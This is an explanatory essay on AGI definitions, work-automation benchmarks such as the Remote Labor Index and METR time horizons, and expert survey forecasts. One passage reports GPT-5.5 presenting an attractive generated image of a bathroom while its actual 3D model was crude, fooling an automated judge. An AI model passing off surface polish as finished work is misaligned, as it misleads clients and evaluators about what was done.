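Results for newer models come from GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test based on longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The gain is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional, and OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

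### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI systems on whole projects, most of which clients had already paid for. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought examples of their past work, including the client's instructions, the files and the finished product. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240, worth a total of $143,991. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours.

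In one project, the freelancer made a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another project was to arrange the song "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. An AI agent (a model that can use a computer to carry out a task) gets the same instructions and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the instructions at least as well as the freelancer's does. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects in which it succeeds.

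In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46 percent of the agents' products were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent included corrupt or unusable files. Some products had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple web graphics.

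Scores rose considerably in 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 4.2 percent early in the year. In July, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, whose score equals about 38 of 240 projects. Fable 5 still leads Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which has no results yet for GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

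Some of this improvement came from a better harness rather than better models. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticizes their work before they submit it. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which is more expensive to run. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 can be compared more directly because both used the new harness, although their budgets differed.

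Projects vary widely in price, so here too the results depend on whether one counts tasks or money. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but would have earned only $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total, because it succeeded mainly at cheap ones. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but would have earned more, $1,180 against $858.

Mazeika and colleagues also use the projects as a frozen list, to track how much AI reduces the cost of the same work over time. For each project they take the cheapest acceptable product, whether a person or an AI made it:

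cost reduction = 1 − (total of the cheapest acceptable costs ÷ total human cost)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them. If an AI can do the first for $10 but fails at the others, the total falls from $1,000 to $910, or 9 percent. The formula doesn't include what the client spends on failed attempts or on checking the work, which could be a lot at present success rates. If Fable 5 used its full $150 limit on every project, it would spend about $950 for each success, compared with an average human price of about $600. It may use much less than the limit, but a client who doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed has to pay for the failures too.

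The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time in the original study, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly all the products were failures. Two people who each accepted 3 percent of products at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. To guard against mistaken passes, the researchers checked every product that evaluators had marked as successful. They expect agreement to fall as the agents improve and the decisions become harder.

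Replacing the evaluators with an AI would be worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results for older AI models matched those of human judges. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the score from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. To notice the difference, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do poorly.

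### Why complete projects are harder

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74 percent on GDPval at a time when the best score on the RLI was 4 percent. Task length does not seem to explain the gap, although RLI projects average 29 hours and GDPval tasks average 7. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a test of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. The best model scored only 30 percent on it, even though the tasks took experts about two hours on average. Within the RLI, too, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but could finish some long ones in minutes.

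The kind of product explains more of the difference. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Many RLI projects require 3D models, videos or drawings, so an agent has to operate specialized software and check the result visually to find and correct its mistakes.

A complete project also has more parts that can go wrong. Suppose a project has ten parts and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten will be right only 35 percent of the time. The same work would score 90 on a test that graded the parts separately and 35 on one that graded whole projects.

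This may partly explain the results of AA-Briefcase, a test that the company Artificial Analysis built around projects lasting several weeks. The model has to work from thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model but met all of them on just 3 percent of tasks. Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that could be found only by combining several sources.

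Finding the relevant information is a large part of many jobs, but GDPval and the RLI both supply it with the task, so missing information can't explain the gap between those two tests. Finding information probably matters more on AA-Briefcase and on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In one GDPx assignment, a model has to search about 2,000 files for facts about the purchase of a snack company.

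GDPx gives the most recent results for several leading models. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6 percent. Every model scored zero in law. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had presented Astra as leading in professional work, though a model can lead its competitors and still fail at most of that work.

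The GDPx scores probably understate what some models can do. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Astra would rank first without the three fields where the filters were active. The test covers expert work in eleven fields, concentrates on difficult, highly paid specialties, and deliberately leaves out fields such as government, real estate and insurance. A score of 12 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 12 percent of the economy's work.

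The RLI has a similar limit. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, relies on an early figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 and is broader than the evidence. The RLI's projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the researchers left out teamwork, physical work and anything that required talking with the client. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could succeed at every project and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

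Brand and Burnham expect systems that score highly on such tests to change jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results, as programmers have begun to do. That would be a major change in how people work, but the systems would not be "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's sense.

### Whether current systems already qualify

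Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who reports the claim in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, disagreed. She pointed to useful things people do that the model couldn't, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

The vending machine is a good example of what the model lacked, but a system could outperform people at most work and still be bad at running a small business. Opus 4.5's automation rate of 3.75 percent on the RLI is better evidence for Cotra, because the benchmark covers many kinds of work. Ball's claim is more plausible for isolated digital tasks, where GPT-5.2 Pro was producing better work than professionals more often than not. Extending the claim to OpenAI's definition would require counting those tasks as most economically valuable work and ignoring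 the requirement of autonomy.

Some people who think AGI is already here concede that models can't yet do whole jobs, but say the models are intelligent enough and only lack the right harness. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. In early 2026 his examples included managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, learning from more than about a week of experience, and dealing with people who are trying to cheat. He also argues that building the harness is a large part of the challenge, so AGI doesn't exist until someone has built it.

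Cotra agrees that a better harness wouldn't be enough. She thinks agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which would explain why they can outperform experts at one-shot tasks but still fail at long, open-ended projects. When the RLI researchers gave Opus 4.5 better software and much more time than earlier models had, it still completed only about 4 percent of projects.

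The harness does affect scores, though. GPT-5 completed twice as many RLI projects when it worked through typed commands as when it had to operate a screen and mouse, and GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on its harness. Nobody can know how much ability a model lacks until people have tried hard to build a good harness for it, so low scores on a new test are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

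Todd's second reply depends on what the definition is for. OpenAI's definition refers to systems that outperform humans, and a model without a harness doesn't outperform anyone at running a project. But if engineers could assemble the harness in a week from existing parts, a government preparing for AGI would be unwise to wait for them to do it. If the work would take five years, calling the model AGI today would be misleading.

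Cotra and Todd both prefer using more precise milestones to arguing about the word "AGI". Todd suggests asking separately when AI will be able to automate coding, AI research, most remote work, scientific research in general, and the production of its own chips and power. He also lists the point at which AI can do most economically important tasks, including those that require robots, more efficiently than people. AI could reach some of these milestones years before others.

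Cotra proposes a "self-sufficient AI population", a set of AI systems, with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The systems must already be in use, so AI that could run a power plant but had no robots there would not count. Cotra accepts this requirement because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

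Her milestone avoids the problem of defining "most," because the necessary tasks are those that keep the AI population running. It includes mining, construction and repair, which GDPval and the RLI leave out. But it omits much of what people pay each other to do. A self-sufficient AI population would not need home health aides or marriage counselors, both of which are on Nilsson's list.

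## How a threshold turns into a date

A forecaster can put a date on AGI by choosing a measure of ability that has grown steadily, deciding what level of it counts as AGI, and extending the trend to that level. A stricter definition sets a higher level and so gives a later date.

If the measure doubles every d months, raising the threshold by a factor of k delays the date by:

delay = d × log2(k)

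Here log2(k) is the number of doublings needed to multiply a measure by k. If the measure doubles every 6 months, a threshold 8 times as high takes 3 more doublings, or 18 months. The current level doesn't appear in the formula, so two forecasters who agree on the doubling time but disagree about how capable today's systems are will give different dates for each threshold, with the same number of months between thresholds.

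### METR's time horizon

Forecasters often use METR's time horizon for this calculation. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express a model's ability in human working time. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

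METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates the figure:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. It has the model attempt each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
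3. It fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent.

The curve has a simple form:

log-odds of success = α − β × log2(t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and t is the time a person needs for the task. A more capable model has a higher α. Each time t doubles, the log-odds fall by β. At a 50 percent chance of success, the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power of α/β.

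The doubling time depends on which models one includes. METR (2026) calculated 196 days for models since 2019, which it rounds up to 7 months, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Many forecasters use about 4 months for the recent trend.

### AGI relative to a length of task

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2023 that a definition of AGI should also specify a length of time. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts who are given time t on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would have to recognize objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would have to found a startup or become proficient in a new field. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at nearly everything, because people can almost always divide longer projects into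 shorter parts.

Ngo judged in 2023 that existing systems were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. His date for AGI therefore depends on which task length is chosen.

The standard for t-AGI is much more demanding than METR's time horizon, though both are expressed as lengths of time. A t-AGI must beat experts on most cognitive tasks, while METR's horizon covers mainly software tasks and requires success only half the time, so a 16-hour horizon does not make a model a 16-hour AGI.

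### From 16 hours to a work-year

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). Suppose one forecaster calls a system AGI when its horizon reaches a month of full-time work, and another when it reaches a year.

| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Time at 4 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
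|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Difference | 3.6 | 14 months | 25 months |

Starting from May 2026, the faster trend reaches a work-month in July 2027 and a work-year in September 2028. The slower trend reaches them in May 2028 and June 2030. These dates only illustrate the arithmetic, because METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

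*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would grow to a work-year after 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, in July 2028. That is only two months earlier than the date calculated from a 16-hour horizon and a 4-month doubling time.

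The agreement gives some confidence in the trend, but any single starting point is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at a 4-month doubling time. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of its upper limit. David Rein of METR called the estimate "extremely noisy" on Twitter.

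Doubling times seem more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With a 4-month doubling time, an error of that size would move every date in the table by about 5 months and leave the time between the work-month and work-year dates unchanged. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time too.

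The formula also shows how changing only the definition can change a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reduced the horizon he requires for an "automated coder" from three years of work to one. This factor of 3 equals 1.6 doublings, so the date moves forward by about 6 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months.

### Requiring more reliable success

An employer would rarely keep someone who failed at half of her assignments. METR therefore also reports an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it expects a model to succeed four times out of five. Its original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. The 50 percent horizon is 10.7 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. Requiring 80 percent success therefore delays a forecast by about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and by about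 24 months if it doubles every 7. Raising the threshold from 16 hours to a work-month causes the same delay.

The difference is so large because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. At 80 percent, success is four times as likely as failure, so the log-odds are 1.39, compared with zero at 50 percent. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.4, so the task length has to halve 3.4 times to raise the success rate from 50 to 80 percent. The same curve would put its 99 percent horizon at about 7 seconds.

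That last figure is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Using a different curve would also change the figure a lot. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's success rate halves with each fixed addition to the task's length, as it would if the agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Under that model, with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 would have an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, over three times METR's estimate, and a 99 percent horizon of about 4 minutes. If a definition requires near-perfect reliability, the forecast date therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

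Running a model several times does not always raise its success rate to 80 percent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50 percent. Unlimited attempts, with a perfect way to pick out the successful ones, would raise that only to 67 percent.

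### "Every task" and "most tasks"

OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at most economically valuable work, while high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires every task. Suppose each of 20 tasks has a 95 percent chance of being within a machine's ability by a certain date. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines can do all 20 by then is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36 percent, while the chance that they can do more than half is over 99.99 percent.

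If the tasks are perfectly correlated, so that one advance makes all of them possible, the chance of all 20 is 95 percent. Real tasks are somewhere in between. A better language model would help with contracts, translation and customer email, but it might do little for nursing, which also needs a robot. Two forecasters could give the same probability for each task and still disagree widely about HLMI, because one expects a few general advances to solve everything and the other expects many separate problems.

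The date by which AI has a 50 percent chance of being able to do "every task" can also be much later than the equivalent date for any one of them. With 20 independent tasks, the chance that AI can do all 20 reaches 50 percent only when each has a 96.6 percent chance. With 100 tasks, each needs a 99.3 percent chance.

Time horizons show the same effect. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the slowest field's horizon is one hundredth as long as the typical field's, and both double at the same rate, the slowest field will reach any given threshold 6.6 doublings later. That is 27 months if horizons double every 4 months, and 47 months if they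 double every 7 months.

By then the typical field's horizon will be a hundred times the threshold. Luke Muehlhauser made a similar point in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. He expected machines to be vastly superhuman at many or most occupations by the time they reached human level at the last one. A forecaster who requires machines to do every task may therefore date AGI years after most of its effects have begun.

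Muehlhauser's own definition of HLMI avoided "every" by putting a number on each condition. The machine had to match the median paid worker in 95 percent of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after no more than 6 months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. For someone interested in jobs, he suggested 70 percent of occupations and 12 months of training, at the same cost as a human worker.

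The jobs version has easier conditions for the share of occupations and the training time, but a much harder one for cost. Suppose a machine can already do the work at 10,000 times a worker's cost, and the cost halves every 6 months. Reaching human cost takes 13.3 halvings, or 6.6 years. The jobs version could therefore have the later date, even though it requires a lower share of occupations.

### Where the arithmetic fails

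The formula can give a date only for what the measure covers. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, as METR partly acknowledges. A program has to be able to score them, none involves dealing with other people or agents, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* also complains that many readers took METR's 2025 trend to mean that AI would replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, within five years.

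METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a definition of AGI requires this kind of judgment, forecasters can't derive its date from a doubling time for software tasks.

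Data from real work suggest how large the error could be. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is 5 doublings, or a delay of 20 months at a 4-month doubling time, if real work follows the same trend. Naam argues that real work follows a slower trend, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did, and in that case the delay gets longer every month.

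Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who, like new hires, know nothing about the project beforehand. A specialist may be up to ten times as fast. A month of work for a specialist that fast would be 1,670 hours on METR's scale, which delays the date by another 3.3 doublings.

Replacing a year of someone's work may not require a time horizon of a work-year. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. A translator who works 2,000 hours a year may spend that time on documents that take two hours each. A system with a horizon of a few hours might be able to do nearly all of her work, while a system that replaced the manager of a year-long project would need a far longer horizon. An economic definition that covers both jobs doesn't correspond to any single task length.

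Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But since difficulty can level off in one range, it could also level off or rise sharply beyond 16 hours, where there is less evidence.

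Collecting that evidence takes a lot of human work. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* points out that timing one person on a one-month task takes a month of that person's work. Timing four people on each of ten such tasks would take 40 person-months, and doing the same for ten one-year tasks would take 40 person-years.

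The trend may also speed up or slow down. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve, and it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But small changes in the doubling time add up. Seven doublings take 28 months if each takes 4 months. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they take 21 months, and if each later one takes 10 percent more, they take 38 months.

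An accelerating trend also makes the definition matter less. Raising the threshold from one work-year to a hundred would add 27 months at a steady 4-month doubling time, but only about 10 months if each doubling is 10 percent quicker than the last. There is some evidence of acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of benchmark scores. But the index doesn't measure task length, and the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update is only slightly shorter than the 4 months forecasters had been using.

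A child-level definition can't be placed on this scale. A six-year-old can't do METR's software tasks, even those that take a professional a few minutes, so her ability can't be treated as a short time horizon that models passed years ago. Her general intelligence consists of abilities such as learning a word from a few examples or guessing what a friend believes, and the time a programmer would need doesn't predict how hard these are for a model to match. There is no factor k between "as capable as a six-year-old" and "able to do a month of software work," so the formula can't be used to work out which comes first.

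A forecaster could extend the trend in scores on a test that children have taken, but most of these tests have a maximum score. The best published result on BabyVision had reached about 90 percent by July 2026, so it can't double again. Even a perfect score would give a date for only one part of the child-level standard, and a machine could reach that score years before or after it learned from as little experience as a child does.

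## What forecasters answer when the definition changes

Extending a trend to a higher threshold shows how much a stricter definition should delay the forecast date. Surveys show the dates people give themselves. The most useful surveys ask the same people, or groups drawn from the same pool, about two or more definitions at the same time, so any difference between the dates can't come from newer evidence or a more optimistic set of respondents.

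### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers held in Washington, D.C., in March 2009. All but four were doing AI research at the time, and six were PhD students. They estimated when AI would reach each of four milestones:

- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is eight or nine years old
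- passing the Turing test
- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize
- going beyond human intelligence

The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last or at the same time as another milestone, but they disagreed about the order of the other three, even though the list seems to run from easy to hard.

One respondent thought Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because passing for human means hiding the ways in which it is superior. Another thought both milestones required the same kinds of intelligence, but that the Turing test also required faking irrationality and emotion. A third pointed out that people get bored, lose their train of thought and care about sex, none of which helps a scientist, so developers would have little reason to build a machine that imitated these traits.

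The third-grade milestone caused a different problem, because forecasters who take it to mean passing the exam can give very different dates from those who take it to mean matching the child's intelligence. One respondent said it might come first because better language processing could let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Results from January 2026 supported this prediction, as the best model scored over 90 percent on college-level questions but below the average six-year-old on visual puzzles.

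The Turing test was ambiguous too. According to *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, some respondents asked which version to consider. The researchers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one with tricks. Respondents who didn't ask may have had the shorter test in mind. The median dates for passing the test were 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent.

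The respondents also considered how their dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. The dates changed by only a few years, although a typo in some copies of the questionnaire gave the sum as $1 billion. Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people.

AI Impacts suspects that people who attend an AGI conference are unusually optimistic about AGI. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. Forty-one percent said it would be more than 50 years before computers could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is harder than passing a Turing test, but these respondents also differed from the conference attendees, so nobody can tell how much of their pessimism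 came from the definition.

### From 90 percent of tasks to 99 percent

In the summer of 2018, researchers asked attendees of three AI conferences when AI would be able to automate various shares of the tasks that people did for pay. The median forecasts gave an even chance of automating 90 percent of tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50 years.

This comparison is unusually clean because the same people answered both questions and only the share of tasks changed. Raising the share by nine percentage points doubled the expected wait. At a steady pace, machines that took over 90 percent of tasks in 25 years would take over the next 9 percent in only two and a half more years. The respondents evidently expected the last tasks to be much harder to automate than the others, as Muehlhauser did with occupations.

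A definition that requires "almost all" tasks is compatible with either number. Two people could therefore accept these forecasts and define AGI in the same words, yet give arrival dates 25 years apart.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016, and it asks about two similar-sounding events. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reproduces the definitions from the 2023 questionnaire. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires that, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than people.

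The researchers' combined forecasts put the two events many decades apart.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates forecast in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap between the dates forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) has shrunk by almost half since 2022, but respondents in 2024 still expected to wait 18 years for HLMI and another 56 for FAOL.

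Sarma and colleagues say FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which could explain the gap. If they were right, the gap would be the time forecasters expect businesses to take to adopt machines that can already do everything.

The questionnaire tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both events. The 2022 version also asks about machines that "could be built" (AI Impacts, 2022). FAOL could therefore arrive while every office and hospital still employed people, so the 69-year gap can't be used to estimate how slowly AI will spread through the economy.

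Taken literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or only slightly later, rather than 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues accept that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, or at least to suggest that it is close.

No individual respondent made this mistake, because some participants answered the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, as the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and the FAOL group has given much later dates in every survey, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

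### Whether the questions differ in some other way

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by a question's wording when the event is essentially the same. Other differences between the two questions could also explain the gap, so they are worth checking first.

Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The FAOL respondents could allow for a war or other disaster, which would make their dates later. But this would explain the whole gap only if they expected a great deal of disruption.

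Suppose the FAOL group expected exactly what the HLMI group did, apart from some chance that a disaster would end AI research for good. The combined 2023 HLMI forecast reaches 80 percent in 2110. A 37.5 percent chance of disaster would lower that to 0.8 × 0.625, or 50 percent. The FAOL group would therefore have to put the chance of a disaster at more than a third for its forecast to reach 50 percent only around 2116.

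Even then, the early part of the forecast would not fit. With the same 62.5 percent, a 10 percent overall chance corresponds to 16 percent on the HLMI forecast. That forecast passes 16 percent before 2031, while the FAOL group did not reach 10 percent until 2037. The disruption assumption may explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

The FAOL respondents also answered questions about particular occupations before the question about all occupations. Adamczewski's examples include truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may notice difficulties that are easy to overlook when thinking about "every task" in the abstract. If so, the earlier questions could have made the FAOL answers more careful, and the later date could be the better one. But those questions could also have drawn respondents' attention to the hardest jobs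 and made them underestimate how far a general advance would reach. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities.

The FAOL group was also sharply divided. Adamczewski worked out how likely each person thought FAOL was by 2080 or 2100, and found one large cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty. The HLMI answers never split so clearly. Some respondents may have thought it practically impossible to automate every occupation, perhaps because they had in mind jobs such as priest or athlete. The instructions were to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, but respondents may not have done so consistently.

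In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts called FAOL "conceptually similar" to HLMI and acknowledged that leaving it out biased the headline forecast. Portfolio reports that after the 2024 survey, AI Impacts researchers still did not know why the two forecasts differed so much, though they thought differences in the definitions and questions might contribute. A large framing effect seems the most likely explanation, with smaller contributions from the condition and the earlier questions.

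### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecasts also change with the form of answer requested. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the number of years until an event had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. It gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability that the event would happen within that time.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
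| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

People asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while people asked for a probability gave it a 50% chance only within 40 years. Both groups were given the same definition, so the 20-year difference came from the form of the question. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such effects are usually 10 to 15 years.

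The FAOL answers remain much later whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability, so the form of the question doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. But its effect on the answers shows that respondents don't have a fixed date in mind. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable", which is different from experts disagreeing with each other.

He still recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because readers will remember only one number whatever the researchers do. His combined forecast reaches a probability of 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. He also takes the median of the individual forecasts, where AI Impacts took the average, but has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

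If one group says 20 years and another says 70, a combined date in between may match nobody's opinion. Combining the results does prevent people from quoting only the one they prefer, and selective quoting is a real problem. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The press can be equally selective, as in the PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

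### New evidence and new respondents

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier, although the questions were mostly identical. Researchers therefore seem to have changed their minds far more if judged only by their FAOL forecasts than if judged only by their HLMI forecasts.

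The obvious new evidence was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* attributes the change to researchers' surprise at its success. In 2022, researchers expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they moved the date to 2025. This error is a reason to suspect that their dates for harder milestones, such as surgery, were also too late, but it doesn't show by how much.

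AI Impacts also widened its sample, from authors at two conferences in 2022 to authors at six publication venues in 2023, and the number of participants rose from 738 to 2,778, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The wider sample could explain some of the 13-year difference.

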